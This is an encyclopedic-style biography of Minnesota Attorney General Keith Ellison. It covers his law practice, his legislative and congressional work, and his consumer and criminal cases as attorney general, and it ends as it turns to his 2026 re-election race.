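# Keith Ellison's career: Minneapolis lawyer, congressman and Minnesota attorney general

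## Legal training, law practice and the powers of a state attorney general

Keith Ellison (born 1963) is an American lawyer and politician who has been attorney general of Minnesota, the state's elected chief legal officer, since January 2019. He served in the Minnesota House of Representatives from 2003 to 2007 and in the U.S. House of Representatives from 2007 to 2019. In 2017 and 2018 he was deputy chair of the Democratic National Committee, which runs the national party. He won a third term as attorney general in November 2026. Ellison belongs to the Democratic-Farmer-Labor Party (DFL), Minnesota's branch of the Democratic Party, which formed in 1944 when the state's Democrats merged with the Farmer-Labor Party.

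### Law school and a commercial firm

Ellison grew up in Detroit and graduated from Wayne State University in 1986 with a degree in economics. He then moved to Minneapolis to study law at the University of Minnesota, graduating in 1990. The Minnesota Legislature's entry on him as a former member, *Ellison, Keith Maurice*, lists both degrees. In February 1989, before he was licensed to practice law, he spoke at a protest over the deaths of an elderly couple in a fire that police officers had started with a "flash bang" grenade. Minnesota Public Radio's archive page *Keith Ellison, a profile* includes the speech among its radio items. By 1992, the station's reports identified him as a member of the Coalition for Police Accountability.

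Ellison's first legal job was at Lindquist and Vennum, a large business firm in Minneapolis, where he was a litigator for about three years. In an interview for Legal Talk Network's *The George Floyd Murder* (2023), he recalled handling the courtroom side of real estate disputes, which sometimes meant recovering possession of a property for its owner. Through this work he saw how many low-income tenants could have used a lawyer, and he began to represent such people for free alongside his paying clients.

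Looking back some thirty years later, Ellison singled out two of the unpaid or unusual cases from this period. In one, the mother of Tycel Nelson, a young man whom a Minneapolis police officer had shot in the back, wanted Ellison's firm to represent her. The partners told him they did not normally take such cases, but he asked them to try something new, and the firm won her a settlement that he described as very large for its time, though he gave no figure. In the other, he persuaded the firm to represent Albert Burrell, an innocent man facing execution in Louisiana, whom its lawyers eventually helped to free. He said little else about his own part in that case.

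### The Legal Rights Center

By December 1993 Ellison was executive director of the Legal Rights Center, a nonprofit law firm in Minneapolis that defends people who cannot afford a lawyer. The job paid less than his previous one. He told the Legal Talk Network that he wanted to do civil rights work full time, and said that his interest came from a grandfather who had been an activist in rural Louisiana.

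Black and American Indian activists and a labor lawyer, Doug Hall, had founded the Legal Rights Center in March 1970. According to the Center's *Our History*, they wanted an alternative to a public defender's office that was overburdened and not always accountable to its clients. Michael Friedman, the Center's director from 2005 to 2020, gave a different account in the Star Tribune's *Minneapolis Legal Rights Center celebrates 50 years of rebalancing legal disparities* (2020). He recalled that there was no public defender organization for trials, and that judges appointed private lawyers who often gave defendants too little attention. In both accounts, poor defendants had lawyers but were not well defended.

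The Center's clients are mostly low-income people and people of color facing criminal charges in Hennepin County, which contains Minneapolis. According to Idealist's *The Legal Rights Center*, the charges range from misdemeanors to felonies, and the Center also defends minors in delinquency court. Unlike an ordinary defense firm, the Center also employs community advocates, who are not lawyers. They investigate cases and find treatment or cultural programs that a court may accept as terms of probation or as a condition for dropping a charge. They also help the lawyer understand how the client lives.

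Friedman told the Star Tribune that 47% of the Center's adult cases and 81% of its juvenile cases in 2019 ended without a conviction, and that its lawyers fully prepared 23% of cases for trial. I would not apply those figures to the 1990s. Even for 2019, they are a poor basis for comparison with public defenders because, as Friedman pointed out, some clients seek the Center out and its lawyers carry lighter caseloads.

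According to Friedman, the Center handled roughly 400 criminal cases a year as of 2020 and had a budget of about $1.3 million that year. About $550,000 came from the state's public defense board and the rest from grants, school and county contracts, law firms and other donors, so a director has to raise money as well as run a legal team.

*Biography of Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison*, published by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, says he oversaw a team of attorneys at the Center. He evidently tried cases too, including homicides. During the 2022 campaign Alpha News, a conservative Minnesota outlet, searched old newspaper reports for clients who would embarrass him. It found two whose convictions date from his years at the Center. A jury convicted Adrian Riley in 1996 of killing three people, and Raymont Osborne was convicted in 1997 of shaking his infant son to death. Ellison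 asked the judge to give Osborne probation, and the judge refused. The article had an obvious electoral purpose, and a client's guilt does not reflect badly on a defense lawyer.

Ellison remembered staying six years, while Friedman and the official biography give five. Five fits better, because Alpha News cited court records that show him at his next firm, Hassan and Reed, by December 1998.

### Trial work in private practice

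Ellison said he made the move because he had a growing family to feed. At the smaller firm, he handled discrimination complaints and criminal defense and continued to challenge the police. One client, Stephen Porter, accused two Minneapolis officers of sodomizing him with a toilet plunger. An F.B.I. investigation cleared the officers, as The New York Times' *‘Gentle Steering of the Ship’* recounted in 2021.

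The case with the fullest public record is a federal murder appeal, the 8th Circuit's *United States v. Crenshaw* (2004). In July 1996, gunmen aiming at a rival gang in St. Paul killed Davisha Brantley-Gillum, a four-year-old girl sitting in a car at a filling station. A jury convicted three men, and Ellison argued the appeal of one of them, Timothy McGruder. None of the eyewitnesses had identified any of the three, and two had picked out photographs of other people. The identification rested mainly on testimony from a gang leader, members of the leader's family and the supposed getaway driver, several of whom hoped for shorter sentences for themselves or their relatives. The judges held that a rational jury could have convicted on this evidence, which is the test an appeals court applies instead of reassessing witnesses' credibility.

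McGruder also challenged the statute itself, a federal law against murder committed to gain or keep a place in a criminal enterprise. Relying on a 1995 Supreme Court decision that struck down a federal ban on guns near schools, McGruder argued that Congress may regulate interstate commerce but not local violence. The 8th Circuit judges answered that the school law had nothing to do with commerce, whereas this one applies only to enterprises that engage in or affect interstate commerce. They upheld all three convictions in March 2004.

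Ellison kept practicing law while he was a state legislator. The Minnesota Legislative Reference Library's *Rep. Keith Ellison*, a profile from May 2006, says he had his own practice in north Minneapolis, handling criminal, civil rights and family cases, and still had some trial work to finish before he could campaign full time for Congress. Only about 12 years separate his law degree from his first election, although his official biography credits him with 16 years as a lawyer before he entered elective office. The figure of 16 is right if the count runs to 2006 and includes his time as a legislator.

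The civil rights work in Ellison's law practice is harder to trace than the murder trials. A case that settles leaves no verdict or judicial opinion, and Ellison's 2023 book, *Break the Wheel*, centers on a much later case, the prosecution of the police officer who murdered George Floyd.

### What the attorney general may do

Minnesotans elect their attorney general every four years, with no term limits. The governor appoints one only to fill a vacancy. When Ellison first ran for the office in 2018, he called the attorney general "the people's lawyer". In his survey answers on Ballotpedia's *Keith Ellison (Minnesota)*, he said this meant holding the powerful to account, and his examples included the seed company Monsanto and the student-loan company Navient.

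"The people's lawyer" fairly describes part of the job, but in law the client is the state. Under the state law reproduced in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Attorney General*, the attorney general appears for Minnesota in the state supreme court and the federal courts whenever the state has a direct interest, and in other civil cases when the attorney general thinks the state's interests require it. The office also represents state officers, boards and commissions, which generally may not hire their own lawyers, so it sometimes defends a state agency in court against a member of the public. The attorney general also writes legal opinions for public bodies and represents households and small businesses when utilities seek to raise rates.

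Within these limits, the attorney general decides which lawsuits to bring. A Minnesota appeals court, in an opinion posted on FindLaw, called this discretion "plenary", meaning complete, and said no other state officer can control it.

Elected county attorneys prosecute most crimes in Minnesota, and Ellison has described the attorney general as "sort of the backup prosecutor". The attorney general mainly becomes involved when a county attorney asks for help, which the office may decline, or when the governor makes a written request, which obliges it to prosecute. Both a county attorney and the governor approached Ellison after Floyd's murder. The attorney general can also bring about prosecutions for unlawful business practices, the area where the office has the most freedom to choose its targets.

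### How a consumer case runs

State consumer protection law forbids deceptive or unfair conduct towards buyers and lets the attorney general sue over it. Minnesota's most important such statute is the consumer fraud act. Its central section, set out in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Unlawful Practices* (2025), covers fraud, false promises, misleading statements and similar conduct where the seller intends others to rely on them in a sale. The state does not have to show that anyone believed the false statement or lost money by it.

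Since 2023 the act has also covered "unfair or unconscionable" practices. A practice counts as unfair if it offends established public policy, is unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous, or substantially injures consumers. The older language about deception fits poorly when a company treats customers badly without telling them anything untrue.

Minnesota also has the Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act (sections 325D.43 to 325D.48), which lists particular kinds of deception, such as passing off one's goods as somebody else's. Section 8.31, printed in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Additional Duties of Attorney General* (2025), sets out the attorney general's powers to enforce laws of this kind. It doesn't name the Uniform Act among the statutes it lists, but it expressly extends to other laws on unlawful business practices.

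A case often starts with complaints from customers. The attorney general needs only information that gives reasonable ground to believe someone has broken one of these laws or is about to. The office can then demand evidence before filing a lawsuit and without asking a judge. It may send written questions, which the recipient must answer within 20 days, and it may require documents or sworn testimony on 15 days' notice. If the recipient refuses, the office can ask a district court to order compliance. These requests, which lawyers call civil investigative demands, can also go to third parties, and a company often learns of an investigation only when one arrives, according to the law firm Swanson Hatch's page *Attorney General Investigations, Enforcement Actions, and Civil Investigative Demands*.

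Many companies would rather settle at this point, and section 8.31 lets them do so through a document called an assurance of discontinuance. The company promises in writing to stop the practice and may agree to pay money. A court must approve the document. The company admits nothing, but if it breaks the promise, a judge can punish it for contempt.

Otherwise the attorney general sues. The state can ask for an injunction, a court order to stop, and for repayment or damages for the people harmed. It can also seek a civil penalty, money the company pays to the state for breaking the law, apart from anything it owes customers. The maximum in the 2025 statutes is $25,000. The section does not contain the words "per violation", and the total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. If a company misled 10,000 customers, a single penalty would be at most $25,000, while a penalty for each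 customer could total $250 million.

Customers can also sue under the same section, which gives a defendant a reason to settle with the state. If the attorney general wins a judgment at trial, customers can use it as initial proof that the defendant broke the law, leaving the defendant to rebut it. They cannot do that with an assurance of discontinuance, or with an agreed judgment in which the court makes no finding of illegality.

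An order for repayment does not guarantee that victims get paid. Penalties traditionally went to the state's general fund, whether or not victims had been compensated. Minnesota now puts half of the money it recovers in consumer cases into a restitution account, up to $5 million a year, unless the money is earmarked for another purpose. According to the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, the account pays people who have not received the compensation they were due under a final order, starting with the oldest orders. Orders from before 2024 do not qualify.

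### Why attorneys general sue together

An attorney general enforces the consumer laws of one state, while a large company usually sells the same product on the same terms in all fifty. Several attorneys general may therefore act together in a multistate action, which can be an investigation, a lawsuit or a letter. Each state keeps its own claims, but the attorneys general can share evidence and negotiate as a group. The company faces many states' penalties at once, but it also gets the chance to settle with all of them in one negotiation instead of fighting the same case repeatedly.

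Another reason is cost. In 2023, Minnesota created a special account for multistate consumer litigation, which can pay for expert witnesses, reviewing and storing huge collections of documents, and the state's share of joint expenses under agreements with other states. If the attorney general wants to hire a private firm instead, any outside legal contract likely to cost more than $1 million must first go to a legislative commission, and the attorney general must wait at least 20 days for its recommendation before signing.

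## Work in the Minnesota House, in Congress and in the Democratic Party, 2003–2018

### A small minority in St. Paul

Ellison was 39 and practicing law when he won his first public office, a seat in the Minnesota House of Representatives, in November 2002. District 58B covered much of downtown Minneapolis and part of the north side, including the hub of the city's African American community. In a January 2003 profile in the Minnesota Legislative Reference Library, he said that some constituents paid $300 a month in rent while others lived in $3 million condominiums on the river. His predecessor, Gregory Gray, had left to run for state auditor. Ellison had no opponent in the DFL primary and won 66.5% of the vote in November, according to the University of Minnesota Libraries' *Keith M. Ellison*.

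When Ellison entered the Minnesota House in 2003 as a member of the Democratic-Farmer-Labor Party (DFL), Republicans held 81 seats and the DFL 52, with one vacant. Session Weekly (2003), the House's nonpartisan newsletter, noted that Republicans had held a wider margin only four times since 1950. The majority elects the speaker, who appoints the committee chairs, assigns each bill to a committee and chooses which committees minority members sit on. DFL members could introduce bills, offer amendments and argue in public, but they could not make a Republican chair hold a hearing.

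In his first term, Ellison sat on committees dealing with the judiciary, local government, and government operations and veterans. In his second, he sat on committees dealing with civil law and elections and with public safety, according to the Minnesota Legislative Reference Library's *Keith Maurice Ellison*. The main issue of 2003 was a projected $4.56 billion budget deficit. Governor Tim Pawlenty, a Republican, had promised to close it without raising taxes and to keep school spending level. Ellison objected that all of the cuts would then fall on 60% of the budget. His district relied on state aid to local governments for police, fire services and parks, and Pawlenty had already suggested looking for savings in that aid.

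In 2004, Ellison won 84% of the vote in his district and the DFL gained 13 seats, leaving Republicans ahead by 68 to 66 pending a recount in one race, according to Minnesota Public Radio's *DFL influence grows at Capitol* (2004). Ellison spent all four of his years in the House in the minority. In a House profile from May 2006, held by the Minnesota Legislative Reference Library, he called himself "a practical idealist" who tried to work with opponents from the start. Frank Hornstein, the DFL member who sat next to him, praised his passion and friendship. Neither man named a law that Ellison had passed.

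### The complaint against Arlon Lindner

Ellison attracted attention in 2003 when he tried to discipline another member, Arlon Lindner, a Republican who had sponsored a bill to remove protection for gay people from the state's human rights law. When critics brought up the Nazi persecution of homosexuals, Lindner told the Star Tribune that there had been "a lot of rewriting of history." On the House floor on March 10, he said nobody knew whether gay victims had suffered as homosexuals or as resistance fighters. He also presented his bill as a way to prevent AIDS, and warned against waiting until America became "another African continent."

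In *Ethics Complaint Against Representative Arlon Lindner*, Ellison, Entenza and colleagues (2003) accused Lindner of conduct that breached accepted norms of behavior and tended to bring the House into disrepute, both grounds for a complaint under House rules. Six DFL members, including Matt Entenza, the minority leader, signed the complaint the day after the speech. At a hearing the following month, they asked the ethics committee to censure Lindner and remove him as chairman of the committee on economic development and tourism. To show damage to the state's reputation, they read letters from people outside Minnesota who had cancelled vacations there.

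Minnesota Public Radio (2003) reported that Lindner's lawyer replied that his client had never denied the Holocaust and had only questioned how far the Nazis persecuted homosexuals. That is hard to reconcile with another of Lindner's newspaper remarks about gay people, quoted in the complaint: "I'm not convinced that they were persecuted." Hinda Kibort, an 82-year-old survivor, testified that guards at her camp had forced gay prisoners to wear pink triangles.

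The ethics committee had two members from each party, so the complaint needed at least one Republican vote. It got none and failed 2–2. Greg Davids, one of the Republicans, had called the remarks "tremendously outrageous" at the hearing, but The Advocate (2003) reported that he voted against the complaint on free-speech grounds. His reasoning had some merit, because a majority that can punish legislators for what they say in debate can use that power against the minority, which was then the DFL.

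### The 2006 election

Martin Sabo, who had represented Minneapolis in Congress for nearly three decades, announced his retirement in March 2006. Ellison entered the race two days later. Minnesota Public Radio reported that he called for immediate withdrawal from Iraq and a single-payer health system, in which the government pays for everyone's care. On May 6 he won the DFL endorsement over nine other candidates on the fourth ballot at the party convention. The nomination still depended on a primary, in which he faced Sabo's chief of staff, Mike Erlandson, whom Sabo backed, as well as former state senator Ember Reichgott Junge and Minneapolis council member Paul Ostrow.

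Ellison's rivals attacked his character. The state had repeatedly suspended his driver's license over unpaid tickets and fines. He had also failed to pay some or all of his income tax in five years between 1992 and 2000, and eventually paid more than $18,000 after the authorities put liens on his home. Ostrow was the first candidate to criticize him openly, and questioned whether he believed in the rule of law, as MPR News' *Paul Ostrow* (2006) reported. In a mailing to voters, Erlandson asked whether Ellison was above the law.

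The Minnesota Campaign Finance and Public Disclosure Board's *Findings and Order* describes unreported contributions, misclassified spending and mismatched cash balances in Ellison's campaign finance reports for 2002 to 2004. The board's staff sent his committee five letters of inquiry over almost sixteen months. The certified copies came back unclaimed, and the committee incurred a $100 late fee and a $1,000 penalty. The board issued a subpoena in December 2005, and two days later his wife Kim, the committee's treasurer, began filing corrections.

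In 2004 Ellison's committee accepted $150 more than the law allowed from lobbyists and political committees. The Minnesota Campaign Finance and Public Disclosure Board's *Conciliation Agreement* required him to return the excess and pay a $300 penalty, and noted that he had also exceeded the limit in 2002. The state attorney general's office, which he later led, also sued him twice.

Bloggers and anonymous e-mailers drove many of these stories, according to a newspaper report reposted by CAIR, a Muslim civil rights group. Power Line, a conservative blog hostile to Ellison, repeated a count of 55 parking and moving violations and argued that he had treated campaign-finance laws similarly. A $150 excess is a minor slip, but failing to reply on time to five letters of inquiry is harder to excuse.

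In September Ellison won the primary with 41.2% of the vote. Erlandson took 31.1% and Reichgott Junge 20.5%, according to the University of Minnesota Libraries' *U.S. House, District 05, 2006 Election*. Minnesota has no runoff, so Ellison became the nominee even though most DFL voters had chosen someone else. In November he took 55.6% against Republican, Independence Party and Green candidates, in a district that Republicans had not carried since 1962. He won at least 67% in each of his five re-elections. His lower share in 2006 may reflect the attacks, the crowded ballot or both.

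Ellison became the first Muslim elected to Congress and the first African American to represent Minnesota there. Dennis Prager, a conservative commentator, objected to his plan to use a Quran for his oath, writing that America, not Ellison, should decide which book a congressman uses. Virgil Goode, a Republican congressman from Virginia, warned constituents that more Muslims would win office unless the country restricted immigration. The Constitution forbids a religious test for office, and House members take the official oath together without any religious text, using a book only for photographs afterwards. For his photographs in January 2007, Ellison borrowed an English translation of the Quran that had belonged to Thomas Jefferson.

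### Twelve years on the Financial Services Committee

A week after taking his seat, Ellison joined the House Financial Services Committee, and he stayed on it for his whole time in Congress. The committee handles bills on banking, credit, investment and housing, and oversees the agencies that regulate them. A congressman can help change the rules for every bank in the country, though he cannot sue a bank for cheating its customers, as an attorney general can. Ellison's best chance to change those rules came in his first four years, when Democrats controlled the House. Republicans controlled it for the next eight.

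One of his early targets was universal default, a credit-card company's practice of raising a customer's interest rate because of late payments to another creditor. The company would find the late payment on the customer's credit report and use a clause in the card agreement to raise the rate, even if the customer had never missed a payment on the card itself. The higher rate could apply to existing balances as well as new purchases.

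Suppose, using invented figures, that a borrower owes $4,000 on a card at 12% a year, makes no new purchases and pays $100 a month. Interest in the first month is $40, so the other $60 reduces the debt. The borrower pays off the debt in a little over four years, for a total of about $5,130. Now suppose the borrower pays a different lender late, and the card company raises the rate to 28% at the outset. The first month's interest is then about $93, so less than $7 reduces the debt. Paying it off takes almost ten years and costs about $11,740.

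Lenders defended this by arguing that somebody who falls behind on one loan is more likely to fall behind on others, and that a lender that cannot charge risky customers more may charge everybody more, or lend less. The argument is stronger for new borrowing than for existing debt, because a customer who knows a higher rate is coming can stop using the card but cannot undo purchases already made.

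On May 3, 2007, Ellison introduced a bill to ban universal default, with the support of the committee's chairman, Barney Frank. He presented it as the start of a wider effort on credit that would also address high card rates and access to bankruptcy. The bill did not pass on its own, but its subject became part of a broader bill sponsored by Carolyn Maloney, a New York Democrat. President Barack Obama signed that bill in May 2009 as the Credit CARD Act.

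The act generally stops a card company from raising the rate on an existing balance, with exceptions such as when a customer falls at least 60 days behind on that same card. The company may still raise the rate on new purchases after the account's first year if it gives 45 days' notice. So the borrower in the example would keep paying 12% on the $4,000 but might pay 28% on later purchases. The act removed the most damaging part of universal default, but lenders can still look at a customer's other debts.

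Ellison deserves only some of the credit. Congress made the change by passing Maloney's bill, and the Federal Reserve had already adopted similar limits in December 2008, to take effect in 2010.

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office counts protections for renters among Ellison's achievements in Congress. The most important was the Protecting Tenants at Foreclosure Act, a May 2009 law that he championed in the House. Before the act, tenants who had paid their rent on time could be evicted with very little warning if a bank foreclosed on their landlord. The act gave them at least 90 days' notice and let most tenants with a lease stay until it ended, unless a buyer wanted to live in the home. These protections lapsed at the end of 2014, and Congress restored them permanently in 2018.

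By 2014 Ellison was in the minority, and the law he passed that year was narrower. Many of his Somali and Hmong constituents sent money to relatives abroad through specialized transfer companies. These companies needed bank accounts, but banks worried about penalties if any of the money reached criminals or terrorists. State and federal officials both examined the companies for compliance with anti-money-laundering rules. Ellison's Money Remittances Improvement Act, introduced in April and enacted in August, let federal officials rely on the states' examinations. The act reduced duplicate work but did not require banks to accept transfer companies as customers.

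Ellison also served on the Judiciary Committee in his first term and later on Foreign Affairs. In 2007 he kept to his campaign position on Iraq by voting against a war funding bill that set no timetable for withdrawal. The bill passed the House 280 to 142.

### Caucuses

Much of Ellison's influence outside his committees came through caucuses, voluntary groups of members who share an interest. A caucus cannot send a bill to the floor, but its members can agree on demands and vote as a bloc. From January 2011 to May 2017, Ellison and Raúl Grijalva of Arizona co-chaired the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which represents the party's left wing in the House. During those years, the caucus published alternatives to the Republican budgets, with higher taxes on the wealthy and more public spending. These alternatives had no chance of passing the Republican-controlled House, but they gave specific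 figures for the taxes and spending the caucus wanted.

His official biography says he helped build this caucus to more than 100 members. It had fewer than 80 when he stepped down as co-chair, so he can only have helped lay the groundwork for its later growth.

Ellison also founded the Congressional Antitrust Caucus and the Congressional Consumer Justice Caucus. Antitrust law deals with companies that gain or abuse the power to shut out competitors. It often overlaps with consumer protection, because customers who can't switch to a competitor have little defense against bad terms.

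### The contest to lead the party

After Hillary Clinton lost the presidential election of November 2016, Ellison ran for chair of the Democratic National Committee (DNC). The chair raises money, supports state parties and oversees the presidential nominating process. Ellison had backed Senator Bernie Sanders against Clinton in that year's primaries, but his support in the race for chair extended beyond the Sanders camp. His supporters included Sanders, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the AFL-CIO (the country's largest union federation), the civil rights leader John Lewis, and the Senate Democrats' outgoing and incoming leaders, Harry Reid and Chuck Schumer. Many commentators still treated the race as a rematch between the Sanders and Clinton camps.

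People close to Obama were uneasy about Ellison and encouraged the labor secretary, Tom Perez, to run. Some Democrats objected that a sitting congressman could not do the job full time. Ellison promised to resign his seat if he won.

The more personal objections concerned the Nation of Islam, a Black nationalist religious movement whose leader, Louis Farrakhan, has a long record of antisemitic statements. Ellison had defended Farrakhan in his youth and had helped organize Minnesotans for the Million Man March, which Farrakhan led in 1995. The issue had already come up in 2006, when Ellison wrote to a Jewish community organization in Minnesota that the movement was antisemitic and that he should have recognized this sooner. During the DNC race, CNN reviewed his early writings and public statements and reported finding nothing antisemitic in them, though it documented his support for people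 who held antisemitic views.

Ellison also drew criticism for a 2010 recording in which he asked why American policy in a region of 350 million people should depend on what was good or bad for "a country of 7 million," meaning Israel. The Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group, said this raised serious concerns about whether he could represent the party's traditional support for Israel. Ellison said the recording was selectively edited and taken out of context. Haim Saban, one of the party's largest donors, called him an antisemite, and Ellison's rivals for the post agreed that Saban should apologize. Schumer, a strong supporter of Israel, said Ellison had helped persuade skeptics to accept a firmly pro-Israel party platform in 2016.

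The DNC's members voted in Atlanta on February 25, 2017. On the first ballot, Perez received 213.5 votes, one short of a majority, and Ellison received 200. The other candidates then dropped out, and Perez won the second ballot by 235 to 200, with Ellison making no net gain. The objections may have limited Ellison's appeal, but the totals do not show how much they affected the result and how much was due to Perez's own support among the party's establishment.

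Perez immediately proposed Ellison as deputy chair, and the members agreed. The party's bylaws did not mention such a post, so Ellison had only the role Perez chose to give him. Perez clearly made the offer because he needed Sanders's supporters, some of whom were chanting in protest in the hall. Ellison urged them to back the new chair. He kept his seat in Congress and spent the next 20 months as a spokesman for the party and a link to its left wing. He resigned as deputy chair on November 8, 2018, two days after winning the election for attorney general, to prepare for that office. The DNC did not fill the post again.

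## Elections as attorney general and the main work of the office

### From Congress to an open office

On June 5, 2018, Ellison announced that he would run for attorney general instead of seeking a seventh term in Congress. The post was open because Lori Swanson, the DFL incumbent, was running for governor. Ellison was giving up a very safe seat, but he had spent more than seven years in the House minority, where he could rarely get a bill passed. As attorney general, he could file lawsuits without needing to win a vote. Democrats retook the House that November, but Ellison could not have counted on that in June.

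Ellison won the August primary with 49.8%, about 30 points ahead of his nearest rival. His Republican opponent was Doug Wardlow, a former state representative who had worked for Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group. Wardlow's main charge was that Ellison would use the office "to wage a political war." In their only head-to-head debate, covered in MPR News' *Attorney general hopefuls debate who is extreme* (2018), Wardlow said the job was only to enforce and defend existing laws, and that Ellison should have stayed in Congress if he wanted to make new ones. Ellison called it absurd to expect an attorney general to stay silent while legislators debated health care or guns, and accused Wardlow of hiding his own agenda. At a private fundraiser, Wardlow had talked about replacing 42 Democratic lawyers in the office with Republicans, though he said his remarks were taken out of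 context.

In August a former girlfriend had accused Ellison of trying to drag her off a bed, which he denied. Wardlow called the allegation a legitimate issue for voters. A lawyer hired by the DFL found the accusation unsubstantiated after the accuser declined to show the lawyer a video that she said proved it.

Ellison won in November by more than 100,000 votes, with 48.96% of the total, according to the University of Minnesota Libraries. A candidate from a cannabis legalization party had endorsed him but remained on the ballot, which helps explain why he fell short of a majority. He became the first Muslim to win statewide office in the United States and the first African American to win a partisan statewide office in Minnesota.

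### The prosecution of Derek Chauvin

On May 25, 2020, Minneapolis police officer Derek Chauvin killed George Floyd by kneeling on his neck for about nine minutes. The Hennepin County attorney, Mike Freeman, charged Chauvin with third-degree murder and second-degree manslaughter, but did not charge the three other officers at the scene. On May 31, Ellison accepted Governor Tim Walz's request to take over the case. Three days later, his office added a charge of second-degree murder against Chauvin and charged the other three with aiding and abetting second-degree murder and manslaughter.

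The new charge carried a maximum sentence of 40 years instead of 25, and it fit the facts better. In Minnesota, a person can be guilty of second-degree murder without intending to kill if the death results from another felony. Prosecutors could argue that the way Chauvin held Floyd down was a felony assault and that Floyd died of it. Third-degree murder covers acts that are dangerous to others and show a depraved mind, and it was unclear whether it applied when only one person was in danger. The trial judge dismissed the third-degree charge in October 2020 and restored it in March 2021, after an appeals court interpreted the law more broadly in another case.

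Ellison managed the prosecution and left most of the courtroom work to trial lawyers, including Jerry Blackwell, Steve Schleicher and Matthew Frank. Freeman also served on the team. On April 20, 2021, the jury convicted Chauvin on all three counts, and the judge later sentenced him to 22½ years. The other officers were convicted in state court of aiding manslaughter, and the charges of aiding murder never reached a verdict.

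Ellison's office also prosecuted Kim Potter, a police officer in the suburb of Brooklyn Center who fatally shot Daunte Wright during a traffic stop in April 2021. County attorneys had recommended a lower charge, but Ellison's office added first-degree manslaughter. A jury convicted Potter, and the judge sentenced her to two years, less than the usual sentence. Ellison's office did not appeal.

### Crime and the 2022 election

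By 2022 Ellison was nationally known for prosecuting police officers, and his Republican challenger, Jim Schultz, accused him of doing too little about other violent crime. Schultz promised to hire dozens more criminal prosecutors to help county attorneys. He also said Ellison had "upcharged" Potter for political reasons, and he promised to commute her sentence. The AP reported that Schultz was a 36-year-old hedge fund lawyer with no courtroom experience, which Ellison said made him unqualified.

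At their first debate, covered by MPR News (2022), Schultz mocked Ellison for acting as if all he could do about crime was "sue Fleet Farm." Nine days earlier, Ellison had sued the company, a retailer of hunting and fishing supplies, for negligently selling at least 37 guns to two people who were buying them for others. According to the complaint, one of the guns was used in a 2021 shooting that killed one person and injured 14. The case was still awaiting trial in late 2025.

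Schultz also attacked Ellison for supporting a 2021 ballot measure that would have replaced the Minneapolis police department with a public safety agency. Ellison answered that he had always wanted a well-funded police force. On violent crime, he said he had taken every case county attorneys had assigned him, and that the office also had to represent state agencies and protect consumers.

Ellison was right about the limits of his role, but an attorney general with more prosecutors can accept more requests for help. Schultz promised to hire more, though legislators from his own Republican Party had opposed Ellison's request for money to do the same.

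Ellison won by 50.37% to 49.53%, a margin of 20,815 votes out of about 2.5 million. It was the closest race for the office since 1956. Schultz did better than Wardlow had in rural counties, while Ellison gained in the Twin Cities area. Governor Walz won re-election comfortably on the same day, and many of his voters evidently did not support Ellison. The DFL also won both chambers of the Legislature, and in 2023 it passed Ellison's bill to pay for more criminal prosecutors.

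### JUUL and the case that a product was built for minors

On December 4, 2019, Ellison sued the e-cigarette company JUUL in what became the office's best-known consumer case of these years. He accused the company of breaking several of Minnesota's consumer laws by aiming its devices and its marketing at minors and getting them addicted to nicotine.

Adults could legally buy e-cigarettes, so the state could not simply argue that the product was harmful. JUUL maintained that it was offering adult smokers an alternative to cigarettes, and the state had to show that the company's conduct contradicted this claim. If a company says a product is for adult smokers but chooses flavors, packaging and advertising that attract teenagers who have never smoked, those choices are evidence that the claim is false, and the product's design is part of the deception. Advertising that leaves young buyers unaware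 of how addictive the product is also misleads them about what they are buying.

Minnesota's consumer fraud act suited this argument because the state did not have to show that any teenager had believed a false statement. But the state filed its complaint too early to rely on the ban on unfair practices added to the act in 2023.

In September 2022, JUUL agreed to pay nearly $440 million to settle with more than 30 other states, an average of about $13 million each. Minnesota continued its own lawsuit and became the first state to take JUUL to trial. The trial opened on March 28, 2023. Altria, a tobacco company that had invested heavily in JUUL, was the other defendant. Ellison began the opening argument himself, telling jurors that the companies had "hooked Minnesotan children on e-cigarettes" to make money.

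The parties settled on April 17, before the jury reached a verdict. Minnesota obtained $60.5 million to reduce youth vaping. Ellison said this was the largest settlement per resident of any state, and credited the decision to go to trial. The comparison with the earlier settlement supports him, although a trial also costs more and the state could have lost. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the design theory was correct.

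Ellison used the theory again in January 2025, when he sued High Light Vapes, whose devices look like highlighter pens, making them easy to hide at school. By April the company was banned from doing business in Minnesota. In his lawsuits against Meta and TikTok, Ellison makes a similar argument about their apps.

### Tenants, insulin and medical debt

In February 2022 Ellison sued Havenbrook Homes, a landlord owned by a hedge fund, for failing to make essential repairs to many of its rental houses in Minnesota. The complaint described tenants living without heat, or with mold and animal infestations. Under a settlement announced in March 2024, Havenbrook agreed to forgive $2 million in unpaid rent and pay $2.2 million to tenants it had harmed. It also planned to leave the state and transfer its houses to local housing organizations, which would repair and sell them at affordable prices. The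 first house went on the market in October 2025.

The insulin agreements affect more people. The office had sued the three main manufacturers over deceptive pricing. In settlements announced in 2024 and 2025, all three agreed to cut the cost of a month's supply to $35 for five years. People without insurance probably gain the most, because no insurer negotiates a discount for them. Eli Lilly, one of the three, also agreed to give free insulin to 15 clinics serving low-income communities. The price could rise again when the agreements expire.

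On medical debt, Ellison worked with two DFL legislators, Representative Liz Reyer and Senator Liz Boldon, on a law that covers the whole state, whereas a settlement binds only the companies that sign it. The Debt Fairness Act of 2024 forbids medical providers to deny necessary care to patients because they owe money. It also ends the automatic transfer of a dead patient's medical debt to the surviving spouse and bars medical debt from credit reports. Patients still owe the money, but keeping the debt off their credit reports limits the damage that one unpaid bill can do to their other borrowing. Ellison's campaign in Congress against universal default had a similar aim.

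### Fraud and the 2026 election

Ellison's opponent in 2026 was Ron Schutz, a trial lawyer and Army veteran. Schutz told FOX 9 that fighting fraud would be his top priority (*Ron Schutz says fighting fraud would be top priority as Minnesota AG*, 2026), and he accused Ellison of failing to stop fraud in the state's social service programs. The scandal had already led Walz to abandon his campaign for a third term, and a Republican-led congressional committee had questioned Walz and Ellison about it in March.

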